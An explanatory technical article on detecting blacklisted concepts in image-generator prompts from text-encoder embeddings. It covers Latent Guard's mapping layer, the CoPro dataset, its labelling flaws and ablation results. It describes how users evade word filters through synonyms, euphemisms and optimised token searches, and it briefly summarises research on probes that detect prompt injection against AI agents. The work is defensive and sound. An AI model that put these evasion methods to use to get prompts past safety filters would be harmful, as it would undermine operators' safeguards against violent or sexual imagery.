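# Detecting blacklisted concepts in reworded image prompts from a text encoder's embeddings

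## How image generators read prompts, and why word lists miss rewordings

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. OpenAI's users alone make 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Anyone who runs a public generator has concepts they do not want it to depict, such as murder, torture or explicit sex, and their list of these concepts is the blacklist. The simplest way to enforce a blacklist is to refuse every prompt that contains a listed word, but users get around that by asking for the same picture in other words.

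The detectors described here examine the numbers that the generator computes from a prompt before it draws anything, rather than the prompt's wording. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) set out the method that defined this approach.

### From words to vectors to a picture

Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, first splits a prompt such as "a man gets murdered" (an example from Liu and colleagues) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed dictionary. Early versions take their text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into vectors, from a model named CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which has a dictionary of 49,152 entries.

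*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps. The encoder puts a marker at the start of the text and another at the end, and fills the remaining places with padding so that every prompt has the same length. It looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each token. A transformer, a neural network whose layers let each token's vector take in information from other tokens, then reworks these vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every prompt has 77 places with 768 numbers each, according to *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025). If each word of the example makes one token, the four words and two markers leave 71 places of padding. The encoder outputs a table of 77 rows and 768 columns, where each row is an embedding, a vector that represents a piece of the text inside the encoder.

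CLIP's encoder works from left to right, so each row depends only on its own token and the ones before it. The tables for "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed" are therefore identical, including the row for "man", until the last word. The end-of-text token comes after all the words, so its row can draw on the whole prompt, and Radford and colleagues used that row as CLIP's representation of the text. Qi and colleagues examined this token in Stable Diffusion, using about 2,000 ordinary captions and a set of prompts built to get past safety measures. In every prompt, the end-of-text token gathered more from the other tokens than any other token did.

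The image model never receives the words, only the table. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, and at each step it consults the table through an operation called cross-attention, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, write as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V.

Q comes from the half-finished picture, and K and V come from the text table. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each row of the table is to each region of the picture. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, which set how much each row contributes to that region. The width of the vectors, d, is used only to keep the scores in a workable range.

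Yu and colleagues blanked out rows of the table to find which ones matter. Blanking the row for any single word left the picture's overall content the same. Blanking the rows for all the words changed the picture a great deal, while blanking the same number of padding rows made almost no difference. A prompt's meaning appears to be spread over several rows, although the rows for objects, actions and descriptive words matter more than the rest.

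Newer generators use the same design but have far larger encoders. CLIP's text encoder has 63 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) examines generators such as FLUX.2 Klein, whose encoder is a language model with 4 billion parameters, and Qwen-Image, whose encoder has 7 billion. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium runs three encoders and joins their output into one table of 410 rows.

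### Closeness between embeddings

CLIP's vectors reflect meaning because of how it was trained. Radford and colleagues used 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. For each batch of N pairs, training pushed the image and text vectors of the N matching pairs toward the same direction and those of the N² − N mismatched pairs toward different directions. Two captions that suit the same sort of picture are therefore likely to have similar vectors, even if they share no words.

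The usual gauge of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but the invented vectors below have only two, to keep the arithmetic simple. Each has length 5.

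| Word | Vector | Similarity to "murder" |
|---|---|---|
| murder | (3, 4) | 1.00 |
| homicide | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| boxing | (5, 0) | 0.60 |
| picnic | (4, −3) | 0.00 |

For "homicide", the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and dividing by 5 × 5 gives a similarity of 0.96. Similarity depends only on direction, so the vector (6, 8), which points the same way as the one for "murder" but is twice as long, has a similarity of 1 to it.

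### Four ways round a listed word

Suppose the blacklist contains "murder". A synonym is a near equivalent, such as "homicide". A paraphrase describes the concept in several words instead of naming it, such as "a man whose life a rival has just ended". A euphemism refers to it mildly or indirectly, as in "a witness whom the gang has taken care of". An optimised prompt is text found by an automatic search that the encoder treats like a harmful phrase, although it does not read like one.

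Synonyms, paraphrases and euphemisms overlap, and researchers often group them together. Qi and colleagues, for instance, put all natural rewording under "vocabulary substitution" and call optimised text "symbol injection". The distinction still matters for detection because a synonym keeps the meaning in one token, a paraphrase spreads it over many, and a euphemism also has a harmless literal reading.

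A word filter blocks a prompt only if it contains an exact word or phrase from a list, so it misses all four unless the new wording is also listed. On the synonym prompts that Liu and colleagues wrote for their tests, one such filter did barely better than chance at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. The operator can add "homicide" to the list, but must then add the next word, and so a researcher quoted in The Intercept (2023) said that developers were "just playing whack-a-mole".

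Longer lists also catch more harmless prompts. MIT Technology Review (2023) described the word bans of Midjourney, a commercial generator, as piecemeal; the bans covered anatomical terms such as "sperm" and "testicles". The Intercept found that Midjourney drew a stethoscope but refused "speculum", an ordinary gynaecological instrument. 404 Media reported that Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's generator, refused "Julius Caesar petting a cat", apparently because of the name rather than the scene. A list containing "nude" would block a request for bridesmaid dresses in nude tones, one of the harmless prompts that Qi and colleagues collected. Such prompts are safety-adjacent, meaning they are harmless but close in subject or vocabulary to something forbidden.

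### The two main rivals and their costs

Operators can have a language model check each prompt. This handles rewording much better than a word filter, since a language model can interpret a sentence in context, but it adds a second large model to the pipeline. Liu and colleagues tested one with 7 billion parameters that took 0.383 seconds per prompt. At that speed, checking one prompt for each of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images would take about 2,500 copies of the model running around the clock, each handling one prompt at a time.

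Processing prompts in batches would cut the number a lot, and the wait for a single user is small next to the roughly six seconds Mediasat reports for OpenAI's fastest images. Liu and colleagues warned that the cost might prove unsustainable. It evidently has not for the largest operators, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes language-model checks on every request before generation starts. Smaller operators may weigh the cost differently. They can use a compact classifier instead, but in *InGuard* (2026) a team at Alibaba argues that compact models represent text too crudely to judge risk well, and that scaling them up brings the cost back.

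The other approach is to run a classifier on the finished image. Rewording the prompt does not help evade it, because it examines the picture itself. But it can run only after the generator has completed all its denoising steps, so the operator wastes the full computation on every blocked image. OpenAI checks finished images as well as prompts.

### How to score a detector

Such checks are compared using a few measures. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe.

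A detector can have high recall and a low false positive rate but still have low precision. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are unsafe, and a detector blocks 90 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%, but only 90 of the 585 blocked prompts are unsafe, a precision of about 15%. Precision depends on how common unsafe prompts are, and test sets often contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, unlike real traffic.

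Most detectors give each prompt a score, and the operator blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the detector scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Looking for the concept in the encoder

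The text encoder represents a prompt's meaning as a table of embeddings before the generator starts drawing. A detector that reads this table needs no second large model for the text and can stop a bad prompt before the first denoising step. Liu and colleagues' detector still uses a blacklist, checking for particular concepts so that an operator can add or drop them. The case for reading the embeddings has grown stronger as encoders have become more capable. Qwen-Image already runs a 7-billion-parameter model on each prompt, the same size as the language model that Liu and colleagues treated as the compute-heavy alternative. *InGuard* points out that a classifier on top of such an encoder gets the large model's representation without any extra encoding.

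Another advantage is that the detector reads the same vectors as the image model. If the encoder takes "a witness whom the gang has taken care of" literally, the image model will probably draw a healthy witness, and there is nothing to catch. But this doesn't help with what OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) calls "visual synonyms", harmless words that yield a forbidden-looking picture, such as "red liquid" for "blood". The encoder can correctly represent the phrase as a red liquid, and the picture may still pass for blood. OpenAI took this as a reason to have several layers of checks.

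The vector of a whole prompt reflects every word in it, so a detector works badly if it simply blocks prompts whose cosine similarity to "murder" exceeds a threshold. Suppose, as a simplification, that a prompt's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. Using the invented vectors above, a prompt with one word with the vector of "murder" and three with the vector of "picnic" has the vector (3, 4) + 3 × (4, −3) = (15, −5). Its similarity to "murder" is 25 / (5 × 15.8), or about 0.32, while a harmless prompt that consists only of boxing words scores 0.60. Any threshold low enough to block the first prompt also blocks the second.

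A real encoder does not simply add vectors up, but the problem remains. Liu and colleagues plotted CLIP's vectors for their test prompts in two dimensions and found safe and unsafe ones mixed together. On synonym prompts, raw CLIP similarity reached an AUC of only 0.587. *STEDiff* (2026) found that early tokens dominate the encoder's overall representation of a prompt, so a forbidden concept near the end of a long prompt may affect that representation less.

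Qi and colleagues found that ordinary prompts and natural rewordings of harmful ones formed visibly separate clusters in the end-of-text vectors, which seems to contradict the mixed map. The choice of safe prompts probably explains much of the difference. Qi and colleagues took theirs from a collection of web captions, which differ from the harmful prompts in subject and style as well as in safety. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each unsafe prompt into a safe one on the same subject, so "a man gets murdered" was paired with "a man gets kissed". Only this harder comparison tests whether a vector reveals the concept itself.

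Those two sentences have three out of four words in common, and only "murdered" is relevant to the blacklist. CLIP's training doesn't single out that word, because CLIP learned to match whole captions with whole pictures, and the man is as important to that match as what happens to him.

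## Writing the concept list and generating training prompts

To learn that "murdered" is the word that matters in "a man gets murdered", a detector needs training examples that pair each prompt with the concept it contains. Liu and colleagues knew of no public dataset of that kind. Existing collections of unsafe prompts, such as I2P, with 4,703 user prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images, recorded at most a broad category such as violence. People could have labeled the concepts by hand, but the work would have grown with every entry on the list.

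Liu and colleagues started from a concept and had a language model write prompts around it, so each prompt came with its label and needed no manual annotation. They called the dataset CoPro, short for "Concepts and Prompts". They also published the instructions they gave the model, which explain much about the strengths and faults of the data.

### Proposing the concepts

Liu and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model from Mistral. They gave it a category and a handful of seed terms, such as "murder", "psychopath" and "terrorist" for violence. They asked it to name 50 different kinds of related term and then list words or short phrases under each kind, following a worked example for hate. Requiring many kinds makes it harder for the model to return only near-copies of the first seed.

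The procedure produced 723 concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking and illegal activity. When Liu and colleagues trained on only 75 concepts instead of 578, detection got worse on every test set, though it did not collapse.

A person needs to review the list before anyone uses it as a blacklist. Most of the seed terms for hate are slurs, but one is the ordinary name of a religious and ethnic group, and the generated concepts have the same problem. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) reused 578 of the concepts for their own dataset and grouped them by similarity. Their "discrimination" group contains the attitudes "homophobia" and "transphobia" alongside "LGBTQ+ individuals". If an operator adopted the list unchanged, even a perfect detector would refuse harmless pictures of LGBTQ+ people. Liu and colleagues note that operators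 can write their lists by hand, and leave the choice of suitable concepts to them.

### Writing the captions and their safe rewrites

For each concept, Mixtral wrote captions in batches of ten. Each caption had to be one grammatical sentence of at most 20 words and contain the exact concept word, not a synonym. The concept also had to be part of the scene. Liu and colleagues gave the bad example of a protester holding a sign with "fascism" crossed out, where the concept appears only as a word on the sign. Requiring the exact word nearly guarantees that the label is correct.

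Mixtral then rewrote each unsafe caption as a paired safe prompt, for example by changing "murdered" to "kissed". Liu and colleagues describe this step as removing the unsafe concept while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Training depends heavily on the contrast within each pair. Without the safe prompts, the detector did little better on synonyms than raw CLIP similarity.

The published instruction is looser than that description. Liu and colleagues told Mixtral to turn the core idea into "a very positive statement" and allowed the new sentence to mean the opposite of the old one. They did not tell it to keep the subject or the wording, so many pairs may differ by much more than one verb.

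### Four versions of each prompt

Liu and colleagues made two more versions of each unsafe caption, which they used only for testing. The table shows all four versions for one concept. The last two rows are invented examples that follow the procedure.

| Version | Example for "murder" | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | a man gets murdered | training and testing |
| Paired safe | a man gets kissed | training and testing |
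| Synonym | a man gets slain | testing |
| Optimised | a man gets [20 tokens of searched text] | testing |

For the synonym prompts, Mixtral supplied another harmful term of the same severity, which replaced the concept in the caption. The request contained only the concept, not the sentence, so the replacement does not always fit. For the concept "shoot", one test prompt reads "The police officer gun downs pepper balls to disperse the unruly crowd." Some replacement terms are themselves on the blacklist, so even a word filter catches a few of these prompts. Because every change swaps one term for another, the set has few if any of the longer paraphrases and euphemisms that people use to get around a filter.

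For the optimised prompts, an automatic search replaced the concept with 20 tokens. Over 500 rounds, it looked for tokens that would give the new prompt the same embedding as the original. Liu and colleagues barred the 1,000 dictionary entries closest in meaning to the concept to keep the search from returning a synonym. To save computing time, they searched only for the concept's replacement and left the rest of the caption unchanged, but an attacker can change the whole prompt.

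The data is split by concept as well as by prompt. Of the 723 concepts, 578 appear in both training and testing, and the other 145 are held out of training.

| Unsafe prompts | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 578 training concepts | 32,528 | 3,000 | 8,172 |
| 145 held-out concepts | none | 3,000 | 9,826 |

The validation prompts are for choosing settings such as the blocking threshold before the final test. The table adds up to 56,526 unsafe prompts, and four versions of each give the published total of 226,104. The detector trains only on the unsafe and safe versions of the 32,528 training captions, about 56 pairs per concept.

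The two groups of concepts and three kinds of unsafe prompt (explicit, synonym and optimised) make six test sets. Each set combines its unsafe prompts with the safe prompts for the same concepts. The safe half is therefore the same in all three sets of a group, so at a fixed threshold any difference between explicit and synonym scores comes from the unsafe half alone.

The held-out concepts are a limited test of generality. Mixtral generated them from the same kind of instruction as the other 578, so they test only whether a detector works on new concepts of a similar kind. A human moderator's list for a particular service could differ from both groups.

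### What the "unsafe" label records

CoPro's labels record whether a concept is present, not whether an image of the caption would be harmful. One synonym test prompt for the concept "scars" describes a young girl proudly showing her wounds from falling off her bike. An optimised test prompt for a slang word for breasts describes a mother nursing her newborn baby. CoPro counts it as an error if a detector lets either prompt through.

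The caption instruction explains much of this, because it required the word but not a harmful scene. The six sample captions for "gun" could come from a detective film, such as "Neon lights flicker, revealing a concealed gun in the depths of the alley," and none shows anyone getting hurt. The label is correct for an operator who wants to block all guns, but often wrong for one who wants to block only shootings.

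Liu and colleagues also measured how often the prompts lead to harmful pictures by generating images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and running two classifiers on them: NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which detects a broader range of disturbing content. The classifiers flagged 23.2% of the images from the unsafe prompts, 22.3% from the synonym version and 22.1% from the optimised version. The share was higher for I2P (36.3%) and for Unsafe Diffusion, a set of 932 prompts (47.1%). Liu and colleagues point out that CoPro still yields more flagged images in total than I2P, 39,539 against 1,707, because it is much larger.

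Some of the 77% may still be correctly labeled. Liu and colleagues note that the classifiers may work less well on generated images, and some forbidden subjects, such as fraud, may have no distinctive appearance. But some of the 23% are probably false alarms, since the same two classifiers flag about 6% of images from ordinary captions. A large part of CoPro's unsafe prompts, quite possibly most, seems to lead to pictures a moderator would allow.

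Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), many of whom also built CoPro, blamed the low rate on the limits of the language model. So in *AlignGuard* they kept the 723 concepts but generated 23,690 new pairs with a different model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, and the flagged share rose from 23% to 43%.

They had also rewritten the instruction, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the new wording from that of the new model, but the wording seems at least as good an explanation. The new instruction calls for offensive captions in all circumstances and the offensive reading of any ambiguous word. It now gives a gun beside a puddle of blood as a good example and a polaroid of a gun on a wall as a bad one. The new set, CoProV2, is public, and *SPOT* (2026) uses 1,000 of its unsafe prompts, with their images, to fit and calibrate another safety method.

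CoProV2 was made for retraining image generators to avoid harmful pictures. As training data for a detector, it shares one gap with CoPro. The rewriting step is supposed to remove the listed word and all its synonyms, so safe prompts should never use that word innocently. A detector trained on either set would get few examples, if any, in which "nude" describes the colour of a dress and the label is "safe". Word filters get these cases wrong, and the detector would have to rely on the encoder's embeddings alone to get them right.

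To account for mismatches between text and image, Poppi and colleagues labelled each one separately. They started with 195,000 photographs and their human-written captions. For each caption, they found the 50 closest of CoPro's 578 concepts, picked one at random and had a language model rewrite the caption around it. An image generator then made an image from the new caption, and automatic classifiers labelled the caption and the image.

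| New caption | New image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe | unsafe | 52.3% |
| unsafe | safe | 30.5% |
| safe | unsafe | 8.4% |
| safe | safe | 8.8% |

About 17% of the captions that the model was asked to make unsafe were not labeled unsafe even as text. The shares are rough, since human annotators who checked 1,000 pairs agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels. The second row has the difficult cases for training a prompt detector. Poppi and colleagues give the example of a caption about fraud that produces a harmless office scene. Whether to block it depends on whether the operator objects to the request or to the picture, and a single "unsafe" label doesn't distinguish the two.

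### Whether the safe prompts teach mood

The instruction to make the safe rewrites "very positive" may also cause a problem. If nearly all the unsafe captions are grim and nearly all the safe ones cheerful, a detector could separate them largely by mood, without detecting the concept. The published results neither confirm nor rule out this hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues mapped the trained detector's vectors for the test prompts and found safe and unsafe prompts in clearly separate regions, although they had trained it only to match prompts with concepts. They called this surprising and suggested that general notions of "safe" and "unsafe" emerge from the training. But a detector that had picked up on cheerfulness would produce a similar map. The problem would not show up on the test sets, because their safe prompts come from the same instruction.

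On the other hand, training also required the detector to tell prompts about one listed concept from prompts about the others, which are just as grim. Mood doesn't distinguish these prompts, so the detector must have learned something about the concepts themselves. A direct test would use gloomy captions that contain no listed concept, such as mourners at a graveside in the rain, and cheerful captions that contain one. If the detector relies heavily on mood, it will block too many of the gloomy captions and miss too many of the cheerful ones.

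CoProV2 does not remove the problem, because it reuses CoPro's rewriting instruction. The data of Poppi and colleagues comes closer to removing it, because people wrote the original safe captions as plain descriptions of photographs. But a model wrote all the unsafe captions, so a detector might take a different shortcut and learn to recognise machine-written text. The generated captions labelled "safe" counteract this, but there are few of them.

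### Prompts derived from real images

Liu and colleagues warn that text from a language model may differ from what a deployed system receives, so operators may have to collect and clean data that matches their own traffic. They also recommend that operators generate fresh prompts rather than rely on the released ones. Anyone can download the public detector and its data, including people who want to design prompts that get past it.

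*InGuard* introduces RevGen, a 2026 benchmark of 10,000 prompts written from images instead of concept words. The team at Alibaba collected images from the internet and had a vision-language model write English and Chinese prompts that would reproduce each one. A prompt about a gun therefore describes an actual scene, with its objects, layout and style, whereas Mixtral had only the word "gun" to work from. The team then grouped similar prompts and took a limited number from each group so that no single type of scene dominates. They kept all prompts from one source image on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that a detector isn't trained on a translation of a test prompt.

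RevGen also replaces the yes-or-no label with grades. Each prompt has a level from 0 to 5 for sexual content and another for violence and gore, plus a code for copyrighted characters, five of which count as forbidden. The benchmark includes harmless prompts that lie close to the forbidden categories. The team ran the whole set through five current generators to check that the risky prompts produce risky images. Depending on the generator, 72% to 91% of the images from gore prompts counted as risky, as did 31% to 77% of those from sexual prompts. The share for harmless prompts never exceeded 3.2%.

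These figures are not directly comparable with CoPro's 23% because the generators and the judge are different. A fairer comparison is with the sexual prompts from I2P in the same experiment, where the five generators produced risky images only 3% to 16% of the time.

RevGen's labels also come from a model, Qwen3.7-Plus. A manual audit of about 1,000 images found over 98% of the image labels correct, but it didn't cover the prompt labels that a prompt detector learns from. The gore scale also doesn't rise steadily with severity. Level 2 covers stabbing and torture without blood, while level 3 covers a dark atmosphere or a dangerous object with no harmful action. Every gore level from 2 upwards counts as risky, so the concealed gun in the neon-lit alley would probably count as unsafe here too. The scenes are real, but a model wrote the prompts by describing pictures, and users who want to get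 past a filter write differently.

RevGen is also much narrower than CoPro. It covers sexual content, gore and five cartoon characters, but not hate, harassment or illegal activity. Except for the character prompts, its prompts are labeled with a grade but no concept. Those labels are enough to train a classifier with fixed categories, which is how the Alibaba team used data from the same pipeline. Training a detector to match prompts against any entry an operator adds to the blacklist requires examples labeled with their concepts, as in CoPro.

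## Training a layer that matches prompts to concepts

Liu and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a small network on top of it, the mapping layer, to pick out the word that an operator cares about. The layer takes a prompt and one blacklisted concept and gives each a new vector. Training on the CoPro pairs should put "a man gets murdered" close to "murder" and "a man gets kissed" far from it, so that a detector can block any prompt that lies too close to a listed concept.

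Training changes only the weights of the mapping layer and leaves the text encoder frozen. The image model therefore receives the same embeddings as before, and harmless pictures come out exactly as they would without the detector. However, the layer can use only the information that the encoder already captures. If CLIP's embeddings for "a witness whom the gang has taken care of" contain no trace of killing, training the layer cannot add it.

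### How the concept selects words from the prompt

The layer uses cross-attention, the operation through which the image model consults the prompt. In the image model, the half-finished picture supplies Q, the queries. In the mapping layer the concept supplies them, and the prompt supplies K, the keys, and V, the values. If z_c is the encoder's table for the concept and z_p its table for the prompt, then

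Q = L_Q(z_c), K = L_K(z_p), V = L_V(z_p),

where each L is a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a table of trained numbers. The attention matrix is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d).

The matrix A has a row for each concept token and a column for each prompt token. Each entry is the weight that the prompt token gets for that concept token, and each row adds up to 1. The width of the vectors, d, is 128 in the final version.

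Multiplying A by V gives a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors. The layer does this 16 times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own Q, K and V. A last linear layer merges the 16 results into the prompt's embedding:

h_p = L_p(A₁V₁ ‖ A₂V₂ ‖ … ‖ A₁₆V₁₆),

where ‖ means joining end to end. The concept's own embedding needs no attention, just one more linear layer:

h_c = L_c(z_c).

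The prompt embedding h_p depends on the concept, because the concept sets the weights. The same prompt has one embedding for "murder" and another for "fraud", so Liu and colleagues call h_p a conditional embedding. The concept embedding h_c does not depend on the prompt, so an operator can compute it once for each blacklisted concept and store it.

The concept determines only the attention weights, while the values come from the prompt alone. The query "murder" can therefore give more weight to whatever in the prompt resembles murder, but it can't add that content to a prompt about a picnic. If the concept also supplied the values, every prompt would look like whichever concept the detector compared it with.

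The published formulas don't specify how the comparison combines the several rows that a multi-token concept produces in both h_p and h_c. With 16 heads of width 128 on CLIP's rows of 768 numbers, Q, K and V alone would need about 4.7 million trained numbers. Liu and colleagues report 1.3 million for the whole layer, so their implementation must be smaller than the layer the formulas describe.

### The example sentence, worked through

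In an example with invented scores, the concept is "murder", treated as a single token, and the prompt is "a man gets murdered". After the division by √d, the four words have scores of 0, 0, 0 and 3. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 1, 1, 1 and about 20.1, and divides each result by their sum, about 23.1.

| Word | Score | Weight | Weight under plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
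| a | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| man | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| gets | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| murdered | 3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The invented two-dimensional vectors used earlier show how weighting the words changes the similarity. A prompt of one word with the vector of "murder", (3, 4), and three with the vector of "picnic", (4, −3), had a similarity to "murder" of only 0.32 when the vectors were added, while a harmless prompt made of boxing words scored 0.60. If the first word gets a weight of 0.87 and the other three share the rest, the average is about (3.13, 3.09), and the similarity rises to 0.99. The boxing prompt stays at 0.60 because its words all have the same vector, so any weighted average of them is that vector. A threshold of 0.8 now flags only the first prompt, which no threshold could do before.

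Real tables have 77 rows rather than four. If "murdered" scored 3 and the other 76 rows scored 0, its weight would be only 0.21, and it would need a score of about 6.2 to get back to 0.87. So either training produces much larger gaps between scores than in this example, or the layer skips the padding. Some of the other rows also help the layer find the concept. For example, the end-of-text row comes after "murdered" and can contain information from it.

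### The contrastive loss

The layer's numbers start out arbitrary. Training adjusts them to produce scores like these by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the layer's output is far from what the trainer wants. Liu and colleagues took their loss from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020), which introduced it for classifying images. A contrastive loss falls when one example, the anchor, gets closer to an example that belongs with it, the positive, and when it gets further from examples that don't, the negatives.

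Each training step uses a batch of 64 different concepts, with one unsafe caption for each concept and the safe rewrite of that caption. Every concept serves as the anchor once. When the anchor is "murder", the positive is "a man gets murdered", and there are 127 negatives:

- the paired safe prompt, "a man gets kissed";
- the 63 unsafe captions written for the other concepts in the batch, for example one about fraud;
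- the 63 safe rewrites of those captions.

The loss for one anchor is

loss = −ln [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(sₙ/τ)) ],

where s₊ is the anchor's cosine similarity to the positive, sₙ its similarity to each negative, and the sum runs over all the negatives. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Khosla and colleagues used 0.1, which the example below borrows, as Liu and colleagues don't give their value.

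Suppose there are only three negatives, with the invented similarities in this table.

| Prompt | Similarity to "murder" | e^(similarity/0.1) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man gets murdered (positive) | 0.6 | 403.4 | 0.726 |
| a man gets kissed (paired safe) | 0.5 | 148.4 | 0.267 |
| an unsafe caption about fraud | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.005 |
| the safe rewrite of the fraud caption | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |

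The loss is −ln 0.726, or about 0.32. Without the paired safe prompt, the positive's share would rise to 0.991 and the loss would drop to about 0.009. The layer would then have almost nothing to learn from, even though it still places "a man gets kissed" nearly as close to "murder" as the prompt that describes a murder.

The shares in the last column also show how much each negative affects training. Khosla and colleagues derived the gradient of the loss, which determines how each training step changes the embeddings. In that gradient, each negative's push is proportional to its share. Here the paired safe prompt accounts for about 98% of the total push, partly because the temperature is low. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give it only 44%, with the rest spread over the two easy negatives.

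The example exaggerates a little, because a real batch has many more negatives and even easy ones add up. Suppose there are no safe prompts, and the 63 unsafe captions for other concepts each have a similarity of 0. The loss is about 0.15 when the positive has a similarity of 0.6, but only 0.008 when the positive reaches 0.9. Adding a paired safe prompt with a similarity of 0.8 would raise that last loss to 0.32, so the layer keeps learning from the pair long after the easy negatives have stopped contributing.

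Paired prompts also help to train the attention weights. CLIP's rows for "a", "man" and "gets" are identical in the two sentences. If the layer weighted all four words equally, three quarters of the input to the two prompt embeddings would be the same, and only the remaining quarter could help to place one near "murder" and the other far away. A weight of 0.87 on the last word shrinks the shared part to 13%, so moving weight onto the word that differs is an easy way to lower the loss. This works best for pairs that differ in one word, but Mixtral's instructions let it rewrite much more.

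### Negatives that should not be negatives

*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) gives two principles for choosing negatives. A negative must belong to a different class from the anchor, and the most useful negatives are those the model currently places close to the anchor. Without labels, these principles conflict, because the examples closest to the anchor are also the most likely to share its class.

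CoPro's labels settle this for the paired safe prompts, provided that Mixtral did remove the concept. They are less reliable for the unsafe captions of other concepts. Liu and colleagues kept any concept from appearing twice in a batch, but the list contains near-synonyms as separate entries. If "murder" and "homicide" were both on it, training on a batch with both would push the homicide caption away from "murder", when a detector of rewordings needs them close together. The push would be strong, because the loss gives the closest negatives the most weight.

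With 578 concepts and 64 to a batch, any given near-synonym would appear in about 11% of the batches that contain "murder". This evidently doesn't ruin synonym detection, but it probably weakens it somewhat. An operator training such a layer could merge near-synonyms first, or treat their captions as positives for each other. Khosla and colleagues designed their loss to take several positives per anchor, though Latent Guard gives each anchor only one.

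### What happens without the safe prompts or the attention

Liu and colleagues retrained the detector with one main component removed at a time. The table gives the AUC on all six CoPro test sets, first for the 578 training concepts and then for the 145 held-out ones.

| Version | Explicit | Synonym | Optimised | Explicit, held-out | Synonym, held-out | Optimised, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
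| Full detector | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| No safe prompts in training | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.813 | 0.611 | 0.617 |
| No cross-attention | 0.975 | 0.908 | 0.818 | 0.947 | 0.896 | 0.866 |

Removing the safe prompts hurts the detector by far the most. Its AUC on synonyms falls from 0.914 to 0.607, only slightly above the 0.587 of raw CLIP similarity, though its AUC on explicit prompts is still 0.922.

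This pattern is consistent with the loss. Without safe prompts, the layer only has to identify which of 64 concepts a caption is about, and it can do so by matching words because every training caption contains the exact word for its concept. This task doesn't penalise the layer for placing a harmless sentence about a man close to "murder". In the test, however, the layer must distinguish harmless sentences from harmful ones that no longer contain the listed word.

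The experiment removed all the safe prompts at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of pairing from the effect of having any harmless text in training. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) separate the two for another kind of detector in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of six open language models to flag prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The usual training data contains only conversations that include an attack, and the harmless examples are other moments in those same conversations.

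Trained this way, a classifier flagged 57% of "clean twins", copies of the attacked moment without the planted text (a median over the six models). Adding harmless moments from elsewhere in clean conversations reduced that to 45%, and adding the clean twins themselves reduced it to 22%. The classifier was the same each time. Latent Guard is a different detector with a different task, but this result makes it likely that pairing helps substantially there too.

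The study also suggests a weakness in CoPro. Training on twins did little to stop the classifier from flagging harmless text that looked like an attack. It still flagged 89% of harmless notices that used the attack's formatting. That figure fell to 12% when Kale and Vishwanath put such look-alikes into the training data instead. Preventing each kind of false alarm seems to require its own matched examples. For image prompts, the look-alikes are harmless uses of a listed word, which CoPro's pairs rarely if ever contain.

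For the chat-prompt classifier described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company Astroware generated a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, keeping the topic and the dangerous vocabulary and changing only the intent. This addresses the gap in CoPro, where the safe rewrite keeps the man but removes the murder. Astroware's smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones on average across seven public benchmarks. These figures are only weak evidence for the method because they don't isolate the effect of the counterparts.

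Matched examples can also lower recall. In applications that were new to it, Kale and Vishwanath's classifier caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the ordinary version. Its scores had dropped overall, so a threshold that suited one setting was too strict in the other.

The ablation doesn't show whether the detector learns the concept or the mood from the pairs. A detector trained without safe prompts couldn't have learned that cheerful means safe, so the fall from 0.914 to 0.607 fits either explanation.

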